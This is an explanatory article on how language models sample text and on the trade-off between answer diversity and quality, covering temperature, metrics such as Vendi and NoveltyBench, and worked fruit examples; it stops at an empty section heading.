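# The trade-off between diversity and quality in language model sampling

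## How language models draw text, and what makes a set of answers good and varied

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A much simpler program, the decoder, then picks one at random, choosing likelier pieces more often. This random choice is the most obvious reason the same question can get different answers.

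Whoever runs the model can usually make its picks more or less random. More randomness gives more varied answers, but generally also more bad ones. Researchers call this the trade-off between diversity and quality. It matters most to people who want several answers to one prompt, such as ten ideas for a present or fifty attempts at a hard problem.

### From scores to a random draw

The pieces of text are tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. Practitioners call these scores logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so the decoder has to convert them into probabilities. It normally does so with the softmax function:

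pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Together, these probabilities form the next-token distribution.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order (with a score of 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The exponentials of these scores are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

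The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A token that scores one point above another is about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the two scores are. The formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Even a very unsuitable token gets a tiny share, and a vocabulary can contain a very large number of such tokens.

To draw a token, the decoder in effect lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point, and outputs the token whose segment contains that point. A decoder can instead always take the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it returns the same text every time as long as the model, the prompt and the details of the computation stay the same.

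### From tokens to whole answers

Once the decoder has drawn a token, it appends the token to the text, and the model computes a fresh next-token distribution for the longer text. The loop runs from left to right until the decoder draws a special end marker. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(answer) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × p(end marker | prompt, all tokens)

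The bar means "given". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports the first-token probabilities of two large open models after the prompt "Name a fruit." One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, put only 1.6% on apple and 86% on the bare letter "P", which could begin pear, peach or pineapple. Suppose the next token after "P" is "ear" half the time. The factors multiply because 86 runs in 100 begin with "P" and half of those continue to "Pear", which gives "Pear" a probability of 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43.

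Longer texts allow more variety but also more chances for error. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of only 20 tokens. If every draw carried a 1% chance of a nonsense token, only about 37% of 100-token answers would contain none (0.99¹⁰⁰). Randomness that rarely harms a one-word answer can therefore ruin a page-long one.

### The fruit example

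The same invented example illustrates all the methods that follow. The prompt is "Name a fruit", and each answer is a single token followed by the end marker. Apple has a probability of 0.70, banana 0.15, orange 0.10 and mango 0.04. The remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 1,000 nonsense tokens, so each has a probability of 0.00001.

In independent sampling, the decoder answers the same prompt several times, and no answer influences another. With four answers, a token with probability p is missing from all of them with probability (1 − p)⁴, so it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Summing this last probability over the vocabulary gives the average number of distinct tokens in the set.

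| Token | Probability in one draw | Stretch of the line from 0 to 1 | Average number of distinct tokens added in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.70 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.992 |
| banana | 0.15 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.478 |
| orange | 0.10 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.344 |
| mango | 0.04 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 nonsense tokens together | 0.01 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.040 |
| Total | 1.00 | | about 2.0 |

So four draws give about two different answers on average, although four good ones exist. All four answers are apple nearly a quarter of the time (0.70⁴ = 0.24), and all four fruits appear in about 1% of sets. Drawing more answers can add variety, but mango takes 25 draws on average to appear, and 25 draws have a 22% chance of including at least one nonsense answer.

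Real models can be more lopsided than this. In the same measurements by Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B gave apple a probability of more than 99.8%. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models "Name a fruit" and 95 similar prompts, asking for one word and repeating each prompt eight times. Apple made up about 83% of the pooled fruit answers, and mango made up 77% of the rest. Orange came up 3 times in 828, whereas 14% of people in an older survey of American undergraduates named it first. That survey asked people to list as many fruits as they could, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in procedure is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

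### A good answer and a varied set

The quality of each answer and the variety of a set of answers are separate properties, though people often confuse them. In the fruit example, four answers of "apple" are each faultless, but the set is useless to anyone who wanted ideas. Four different nonsense tokens are as varied as four answers can be, but none of them is any use as an answer.

A reader can judge the quality of each answer on its own, but can judge variety only by comparing the answers in a set. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowdworkers write sets of replies to questions such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set has five conflicting replies, ranging from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", and another has five ways to say "not much". Each of the ten replies would be acceptable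 on its own, and the wording varies in both sets, but the content varies only in the first.

Human judges also confuse quality with diversity. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. To address this, they asked workers to rate the quality of one reply first, and then to ignore quality when rating diversity.

### Marginal and joint distributions

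Probability theory has terms for the same distinction, which dice can illustrate. If you throw two dice separately, each shows every number from 1 to 6 with probability 1/6, and the two numbers match one time in six. If you instead throw one die and read its top and bottom faces, each face still shows every number with probability 1/6. But opposite faces of a standard die add up to seven, so a 3 on top means a 4 underneath, and the two numbers never match.

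The marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one reading, regardless of the other, and it is the same in both setups. The joint distribution gives the probability of each pair of readings, and it differs between them. Separate dice give 36 possible pairs with probability 1/36 each, while the top and bottom of one die give only six pairs with probability 1/6 each. The top and bottom faces are negatively correlated draws, meaning that a number on one makes the same number less likely on the other (here, impossible). Draws can also be positively correlated, which reduces variety. Two people who both read the top face always get the same number, even though each of the six numbers is still equally likely.

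The marginal distribution of a language model's answers determines how good any single answer is likely to be, but how varied a set of answers is depends on the joint distribution. Independent sampling is one of many joint distributions that share the same marginal. It generates each answer in a separate run, and nothing prevents two runs from landing in the same high-probability region. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that pressing a regenerate button ten times often produces the same idea in ten phrasings.

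### Three places where variety can be added

An engineer who wants more than two different fruits from four draws can change the token probabilities, how the draws depend on each other, or the prompt.

The standard approach is to change the token probabilities. The best-known setting, temperature, flattens or sharpens the next-token distribution before the draw. This changes the marginal distribution, so it affects even a user who wants a single answer. In the fruit example, flattening moves some probability from apple to banana, orange and mango. It also moves some to the 1,000 nonsense tokens, because the formula uses only the scores, and a low score doesn't show whether a token is a rare fruit or nonsense.

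Raising the temperature sometimes adds little variety because the model already puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, sampled responses to the prompt "name a Greek god or goddess" at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and got Zeus throughout, in slightly different phrasings. The temperature setting may also have no effect on a model as served. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which ought to remove nearly all variation, 47 of the 105 models as served showed the same spread as before. Those 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward.

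Coordinating the draws leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and alters either the random numbers or the choice among finished outputs. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, describes the tidiest version. The line from 0 to 1 is bent into a circle, and three answers are drawn using three random points exactly a third of a turn apart. Each point taken alone is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, so every answer keeps its marginal probability, but the three points cannot all fall close together. As long as the marginal distribution stays the same, four draws contain 2.8 apples on average (4 × 0.70), however they are coordinated. Other methods push outputs apart by meaning, and may let the marginal distribution shift to do so.

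The model computes its scores from the prompt, so even a very small edit to the prompt can change all of them. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Name a fruit." with "A fruit:", Llama's probability for apple rose from 1.6% to 88.5%. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked for the answer in JSON, a format that software can read. With that request, one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched from answering mango in all 20 runs to answering apple in all 20.

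A prompt can also ask for variety directly, with mixed results. On a panel of 44 models in Parikh's census, "Name an unusual fruit" raised the number of distinct answers from 4 to 12, but two new favorites, durian (44% of answers) and rambutan (34%), replaced the previous one.

### Who wants variety, and who does not

Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models for open-ended work. Those who built writing tools wanted to offer a range of story directions. Five ran one prompt many times to produce synthetic data, such as invented movie reviews, and uniform output was a serious problem for them. One had built a panel of simulated scientific experts and questioned the point of having several if they all gave the same advice.

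Variety matters more when a language model simulates a population, because the spread of answers is the result. Someone who polls a thousand simulated respondents wants minority views to appear in their proper proportions, and the replies can each be plausible without achieving this. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes convincing outputs of this kind as "collectively homogeneous".

Problem solving needs variety for a different reason. If a computer can check solutions, one success among many attempts is enough, and Sato points out that varied attempts are more likely to include one. Variety also helps in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, because training can stall when the attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong.

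Many users do not want this variety. The people Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted consistency on matters of fact, and those who built complex products for the public regarded randomness as a liability. Even these developers accepted changes in wording as long as the meaning stayed the same.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight kinds of task. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" calls for no variety, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" calls for different correct answers. A request for the number of divisors of 196 allows different methods but only one result, and a request for advice calls for different points of view. They also argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may be partly an artifact of scoring both in the same way for every task. On that view, how varied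 a set of answers is depends on which differences count for the task.

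## How variety and quality are measured together

A score for variety must count some differences between answers and leave out others. The simplest scores count differences in wording, which software can do without analyzing meaning.

### Counting words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers, divided by the total number. Suppose a model suggests a snack three times: "Try an apple", "Apples are good" and "Why not apples?" Eight of the nine words are different (counting "apple" and "apples" separately), so distinct-1 is 0.89. The set "Try an apple", "Try a banana" and "Try a mango" offers three snacks instead of one, but it scores only 0.67 because it has six different words out of nine.

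Self-BLEU has the same weakness. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many n-grams a text shares with a reference text. Self-BLEU compares each answer with the other answers in the set and averages the results, so a high value means a repetitive set. Length also affects word counts, because longer texts reuse more common words. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) reduced this effect in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* by always computing the score on a random sample of 40,000 n-grams.

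### Measuring distance in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting this similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of answers is a common diversity score.

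Tevet and Berant tested how well such scores detect variety in content. They used crowdworkers' sets like the two in the previous section, each containing either five replies that differ in content or five rewordings of a single reply. The table shows how accurately the best single cut-off on each score separates the two kinds of set, where guessing would get 50%.

| Task | Distinct-n | Sentence embeddings | Human ratings |
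|---|---|---|---|
| Endings for short stories | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Replies to online comments | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Completions of three-word prompts | 68% | 81% | 89% |

Tevet and Berant's decoding test had language models write the texts and varied the temperature in 100 steps from 0.2 to 1.2. Word counts tracked temperature best. The rank correlation with temperature was 0.76 to 0.91 for distinct-n, depending on the task, and 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. Since human ratings reflect differences in content better than word counts do, Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. In one example, a model at temperature 0.25 ended a story about a burning house with "It was a fire" four times out of five. At 1.1 all five endings were different, but one read "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

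Those models are now very old, but Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in six newer ones with around 7 billion parameters each. A higher temperature increased the variety of words in the models' stories, while embedding distance showed no consistent trend. This is only indirect support for the earlier finding, because the researchers took one story per prompt and measured variety across thousands of prompts. Differences between the prompts could have hidden a change in how much the answers to any one prompt vary.

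### Counting answers that differ for the user

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tries to count how many different answers a model gives, which average distance does not measure. It has 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many ways, such as "Tell me a riddle." Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

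The researchers labeled pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. The scoring program goes through a set of answers in order and compares each with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group whose sampled member the classifier labels equivalent, or starts a new group if there is none. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups after k answers. The classifier was right on only 79% of 100 unseen pairs according to the paper's main text, and on 71% according to an appendix.

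Nonsense can also start a new group, so the benchmark has a second score that includes quality. It assumes a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p = 0.8:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × [v₁ + p·v₂ + p²·v₃ + … + pᵏ⁻¹·vₖ]

Here vᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10 if the answer is new, and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Suppose the answers are apple, apple, banana and apple, each of perfect quality. The first apple contributes 10, the banana contributes 0.64 × 10 = 6.4, and the repeats contribute nothing. Multiplying the total of 16.4 by the factor in front, 0.339, gives the set a score of 5.6 out of 10.

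The number of different answers and the utility score can rank models differently. With ten answers per prompt, the small model Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7 different answers, while the much more capable GPT-4o averaged 2.9. But GPT-4o had the higher utility, 3.3 against 2.8. Gemma 2 2B, another small model, had the highest utility of the 20 models, 4.6, and averaged 5.7 different answers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

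### The Vendi score

The NoveltyBench classifier labels two answers as either the same or different, while the Vendi score allows for degrees of similarity. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapted the measure from ecology, where ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of 10, but if nearly every tree is an oak, the number is close to 1 even if many rare species grow there.

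To calculate the Vendi score of n answers, a researcher first fills a table K with the similarity of every pair. Suppose two answers are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, and a third has nothing in common with either:

| | "An apple" | "One apple" | "A mango" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "One apple" | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| "A mango" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to find the eigenvalues of the table, which describe how its contents divide into independent parts. The two apple answers give 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for what they share and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for how they differ, and the mango gives 1. Dividing by n = 3 makes them add up to one: 0.633, 0.033 and 0.333. The score is

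Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are these three numbers. The sum, with its minus sign, is their Shannon entropy, which is larger when a total is spread more evenly. In this case it is 0.289 + 0.113 + 0.366 = 0.769, and exp(0.769) is about 2.16. Three unrelated answers would score 3 and three identical ones 1. If the two apple answers were exact copies, the score would be 1.89. It would be below 2 because apple would make up two thirds of the set.

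Average distance becomes less informative as variety grows. In a large set divided equally among m unrelated answers, two answers picked at random differ with probability 1 − 1/m. Going from two kinds of answer to four raises the average distance from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875. The Vendi score doubles each time. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five experts judged which of two sets was more diverse. The Vendi score matched their judgments in 87% of cases, and average cosine distance did in 81%.

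Researchers can also adjust how much rare answers count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes versions of the score, some more sensitive to rare answers and others to duplicates. The version most sensitive to duplicates is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 1/0.633 = 1.58 for the example. A related score, the determinant of the table, is zero if a set contains an exact duplicate.

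### Counting only acceptable answers

The Vendi score does not measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a separate quality score. In the fruit example from the previous section, the effective number of answers is 2.74 if every token counts and 2.44 if only the four fruits do. The 1,000 nonsense tokens make the model look more varied without adding any useful answers.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, separate the two properties. Validity is the total probability of acceptable answers, which for the fruits is 0.70 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.99. Diversity is the exponential of the entropy over the valid answers, divided by the number of valid answers:

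Diversity = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) / (number of valid answers)

Each qᵢ is the probability of a valid answer divided by the validity, so the qᵢ add up to one. For apple, banana, orange and mango they are 0.707, 0.152, 0.101 and 0.040. Their entropy is 0.892, and exp(0.892) = 2.44, so the model is as varied as one that chooses evenly among 2.44 fruits. Dividing by the maximum of 4 gives a diversity of 0.61.

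Neither diversity nor validity is enough on its own. A program that picked evenly among all 1,004 tokens would have a perfect diversity of 1, because the four fruits would be equally likely, but a validity of only 0.4%.

This definition treats all valid answers as equally desirable and requires a complete list of them. Such a list exists for US states but not for short stories. For open-ended tasks, researchers often use a quality gate instead, discarding poor answers before they measure variety. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, sample answers in the ordinary way and record their average quality for each prompt. They then keep only each method's answers that score above 95% of that average, and measure the diversity of those answers. If ordinary stories for a prompt averaged 16 points out of 20, a story would need more than 15.2 to count.

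Setting the quality threshold separately for each prompt keeps a hard prompt from losing nearly all its answers. But the 95% figure is a choice, and a different threshold could change which method ranks first. Filtering by quality also leaves methods with different numbers of answers, which distorts some scores. For example, four different fruits in four answers give a unique share of 100%, while the same four fruits in 40 answers give 10%. The share of pairs that differ is less affected because it settles at a fixed value as the number of answers grows.

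### Preference-trained models

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that accounting for quality can reverse a conclusion about diversity. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with post-trained versions. Some of the post-trained models had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and others also had preference tuning, which trains it toward answers that people or a scoring model prefer. Many earlier studies had found that preference tuning reduces diversity.

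One of the two tests turned 108 programming problems into open-ended tasks by describing only the input and letting the model decide what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched, even if their code differed. The other test used 100 creative writing prompts, and a language model judged the stories.

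The base models' programs looked more diverse than those of the preference-tuned models when measured by embedding distance, but less diverse when the measure also took validity into account. The stories showed the same reversal. The base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 70 out of 100 for variety alone, and Tulu 3 8B, a preference-tuned model built on it, scored 25. Their average quality scores were 32 and 91, respectively. When the researchers weighted the difference between each pair of stories by the quality of both, the base model scored 9.9 and Tulu scored 19.0.

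The valid programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning. The preference-tuned models did better overall because more of their programs were valid. Someone who can easily generate many programs and discard the invalid ones might still prefer the less reliable models for their variety.

Preference tuning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning is also less certain than its advantage over base models. The paper's overall test for stories favors preference tuning, but its figures for individual models are mixed. For example, with one prompt, Tulu 3 70B scored 22.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 16.0 after preference tuning.

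### Comparing methods along a frontier

Most sampling methods have at least one setting that trades quality for variety, so comparing methods at a single setting can be misleading. Suppose method A has a validity of 0.99 and a diversity of 0.61, while method B has a validity of 0.90 and a diversity of 0.75. B's higher diversity may only be due to a setting that favors variety. If A reaches a diversity of 0.80 when adjusted to a validity of 0.90, A is the better method at that validity.

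Researchers can compare methods fairly by running each one at many settings and plotting quality against diversity. A method's quality-diversity frontier is the set of points that no other setting of that method beats on both measures. Banayeeanzade and colleagues draw these frontiers by varying both the temperature and each method's own parameter, since different methods can do best at different temperatures. They also report the highest diversity each method reaches with validity at 0.8 or above. If two methods' frontiers cross, the better method depends on how many bad answers the user will tolerate.

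Guo and colleagues argue that one fixed temperature is enough, because the ranking of most of their models stayed the same as the temperature changed. This is a reasonable shortcut for ranking models by diversity, but not for comparing sampling methods, because their settings can affect quality in quite different ways.

### Weaknesses of judges and embeddings

Software can check whether a program runs, but for stories or advice most researchers use another language model as the judge. These judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the judge matched human labels 89.9% of the time, and human annotators matched one another 91.6% of the time. People agreed less about genre, tone and style than about quality, so human labels are a less reliable standard for diversity.

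Averages like these can hide systematic errors. The studies that *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews found that judges are influenced by the order and length of answers, tend to score leniently, and often miss errors that researchers inserted on purpose. Leniency is a particular problem in a quality gate, because damaged answers that pass can raise the diversity score. Judges also favor text they generated themselves, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes, and a judge can give very consistent scores that barely follow human ones. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) uses a language model's ratings to decide which diversity metrics are good, because human ratings are expensive and mix variety with quality, but its conclusions then depend on the judge.

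With embeddings, the result depends on which differences the network has learned to represent. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 by language models on the same topics. An embedding of meaning gave nearly identical average distances, 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the model essays. An embedding of style gave 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the model essays.

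A Vendi score of 12 means little without the name of the embedding model, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model. Rankings may depend less on this choice than scores do. The main conclusions of *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) held under five different embedding models. Adding a second score based on the same embeddings is a weaker check than changing the embedding model, because, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out, a Vendi score and an average cosine distance should agree if they use the same similarities.

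Different kinds of diversity scores agree only partly. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared average scores from word counts, embeddings and a judge across test conditions and found rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67. The word counts were already close to their maximum for sets the judge rated 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising to the top level.

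## Temperature

Temperature is a number, T, that sets how strongly the decoder favors likely tokens. The decoder raises every probability in the next-token distribution to the power 1/T, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one again:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / [p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T)]

Most software gets the same result by dividing each score by T before the softmax. At T = 1 the scores are unchanged. A token that scores one point above another is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. The tokens' ranking by probability is the same at every temperature.

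As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding. The formula is undefined at zero, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 picks the most likely token. As T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely, including the end marker. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would then generate about 100,000 random tokens, on average, before stopping.

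The name comes from physics, where the probability of a state with energy E at temperature T is proportional to exp(−E/T). A hot system moves among many states, but as it cools it spends more of its time in those with the lowest energy. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a 1985 paper by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski on Boltzmann machines, which are networks of units that switch on and off at random according to this law. A high temperature lets the network escape from poor arrangements, and gradual cooling lets it settle into a good one. In a language model, a token's score corresponds to negative energy.

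### What temperature does to the fruit example

The table applies the formula to the invented model that answers "Name a fruit". The last column gives the average number of different fruits in four independent answers, not counting nonsense answers.

| T | apple | banana | orange | mango | 1,000 nonsense tokens together | Different fruits in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
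| 0.5 | 93.5% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.00002% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 70% | 15% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1.96 |
| 1.25 | 57.6% | 16.8% | 12.1% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 2.11 |
| 1.5 | 42.2% | 15.1% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 24.9% | 1.99 |
| 2 | 17.1% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 64.5% | 1.19 |
| no limit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.02 |

As the temperature rises, apple loses a great deal of probability. Little of it goes to the other fruits: mango rises from 4% to 6.3% and then falls back to 4.1%. Most goes to the nonsense tokens because there are so many of them. At T = 1, apple is 70,000 times as likely as any one nonsense token. At T = 2, the ratio is the square root of that, about 265, so the 1,000 nonsense tokens together are nearly four times as likely as apple.

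More generally, if m equally likely tokens share a total probability ε, their combined weight before the final division is

m × (ε/m)^(1/T) = ε^(1/T) × m^(1 − 1/T)

Above T = 1, this weight grows with m, even if ε stays the same. If the fruit model spread its 1% of nonsense over 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, nonsense would take 61% of the probability at T = 1.5, rather than 25%. Below T = 1, the exponent of m is negative, so a long tail shrinks faster than a short one. This is why low temperatures suppress rare errors so effectively. Developers who want a high temperature usually cut off the tail as well, for example with top-k.

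The example shows a trade-off between validity and diversity, as measured in the previous section. The effective number of fruits, ignoring nonsense, rises from 2.44 at T = 1 to 3.13 at T = 1.5 and 3.47 at T = 2, while validity falls from 0.99 to 0.75 and then 0.35. But raising the temperature hardly helps someone who draws four answers. The average number of different fruits they get is 1.96 at T = 1 and peaks at about 2.1, near T = 1.25.

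Raising the temperature does more harm to longer answers. If every token in a 20-token answer carried the same risk of nonsense as the fruit, 82% of answers would contain none at T = 1, but only 20% at T = 1.25. These figures are only an illustration, because in real models the risk varies greatly from token to token.

### Applying temperature to tokens or to whole texts

The decoder applies the formula afresh at each token, which researchers call local temperature. Global temperature applies the same operation to the probabilities of complete texts:

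p_T(text) = p(text)^(1/T) / [sum of p(text′)^(1/T) over all possible texts]

Applying temperature to each token has the same effect as applying it to whole answers when answers are a single token long, but for longer answers the two methods can move probability in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers "Mango" 40% of the time and otherwise begins with "The" and continues with one of ten equally likely fruits, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. Lowering the temperature for each token makes "Mango" less likely, while lowering it for whole answers makes "Mango" more likely.

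| T | Probability of "Mango", local temperature | Probability of "Mango", global temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 82% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 21% |

A low local temperature favors "The" because it is the most likely first token, whereas a low global temperature favors "Mango" because it is by far the most likely complete answer. Raising the temperature reverses both effects.

The difference arises because local temperature does not account for whether an opening leads to one likely text or to many unlikely ones. To apply global temperature one token at a time, the decoder would have to multiply the weight of each possible next token by the sum of p(continuation)^(1/T) over everything that could follow it. At T = 0.5, this sum, which local temperature leaves out, is 1 for "Mango" and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for "The".

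Computing the factor exactly is infeasible for ordinary text because there are too many possible continuations. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that even in the limit at zero, finding the single most likely text is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Above T = 1, the sum over all texts may also be infinite unless the engineer limits their length.

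The same paper says that global temperature tends to preserve the coherence and fluency of the original model. This is plausible at low temperatures, since global temperature never changes which of two complete texts is more likely. It is less convincing at high temperatures, because bad texts vastly outnumber good ones and raising the global temperature moves probability toward large groups of unlikely texts, just as raising the local temperature moves it toward large groups of unlikely tokens.

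Using local temperature as a cheap substitute doesn't work in general, as Kempton and Burrell (2025) showed. Karan and Du (2026) explored Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a difficult distribution through many small random changes. A simple version works like this for texts of a fixed length. The program starts with a finished draft, picks a random position, and lets the model rewrite everything after it at T = 1. It accepts the new draft with probability

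min{1, [p(new)/p(old)]^(1/T − 1)}

and otherwise keeps the old one. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the program always accepts a likelier draft, and accepts one that is half as likely half the time. In the mango example, treating all the answers as the same length, it would always accept a change from "The pear" to "Mango", but would accept the opposite change only 15% of the time (0.06/0.40). After enough steps, the drafts follow the global distribution. The price is that the model has to generate many partial texts to deliver one answer.

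Another approach is to generate a pool of texts with local temperature and then correct their weights, as *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* does before selecting a varied subset. Each text gets the weight p(text)^(1/T) divided by the probability with which local temperature generated it. At T = 0.5, the answer "Mango" would get ten times the weight of "The pear", which would raise its share from 31% to 82% in a very large pool. Reweighting cannot add texts that the pool lacks, so a small pool may give a poor approximation.

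### Stories, poems and arguments

Nearly all experiments use local temperature. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* cites earlier researchers, including Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), who found that more randomness reduces coherence or quality without necessarily increasing diversity.

In the same paper's test, from October 2026, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten stories for each of 100 prompts, and the researchers measured the average embedding distance within each set on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 increased the distance from 0.116 to 0.138. Stories that people had written for the same prompts scored 0.297, so the higher temperature closed about an eighth of the gap. A version of the model that the researchers had trained for diversity scored 0.215 at a temperature of 0.8. The model is small and the temperature range is narrow,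 but people are most likely to use temperatures in that range.

Guo and colleagues found that stories generated at higher temperatures had a more varied vocabulary, but the variety of sentence structures fluctuated without a clear direction for most of their six models. It fell for some, notably OLMo and Falcon, which were pretrained on much less text than the others. Relevance to the prompt dropped only slightly, which suggests that moderate changes in temperature often neither harm nor improve stories much.

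Zhang, Xin and Zhong tested a larger temperature increase, from T = 1 to T = 1.5, on two open-weight models. Each model gave 20 answers per prompt. GPT-5.3-Chat rated the quality of each answer and the diversity of each pair of answers from 1 to 10. The Qwen3-4B runs at T = 1.5 also used top-p truncation at 0.9.

| Task | Model | Judge's diversity rating, T = 1 → 1.5 | Embedding distance | Quality |
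|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.31 → 4.74 | 0.34 → 0.29 | 8.21 → 7.91 |
| Short stories | Qwen3-4B | 1.89 → 2.22 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 7.10 → 6.79 |
| Poems | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.90 → 2.80 | 0.23 → 0.25 | 7.99 → 7.73 |
| Poems | Qwen3-4B | 2.46 → 2.83 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 7.47 → 7.13 |
| Points for a debate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.71 → 3.58 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 7.44 → 7.26 |
| Points for a debate | Qwen3-4B | 1.72 → 2.02 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 6.89 → 6.78 |

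Quality fell in all six comparisons. The judge rated Qwen's answers slightly more diverse and DeepSeek's slightly less, and embedding distance barely changed except in DeepSeek's stories, where it fell. Yet the wording of those stories became much more varied. Their Self-BLEU, which is higher for more repetitive sets, dropped from 0.17 to 0.07. Tevet and Berant's conclusion that temperature mostly changes form seems to hold for much newer models.

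### When a higher temperature gave fewer answers

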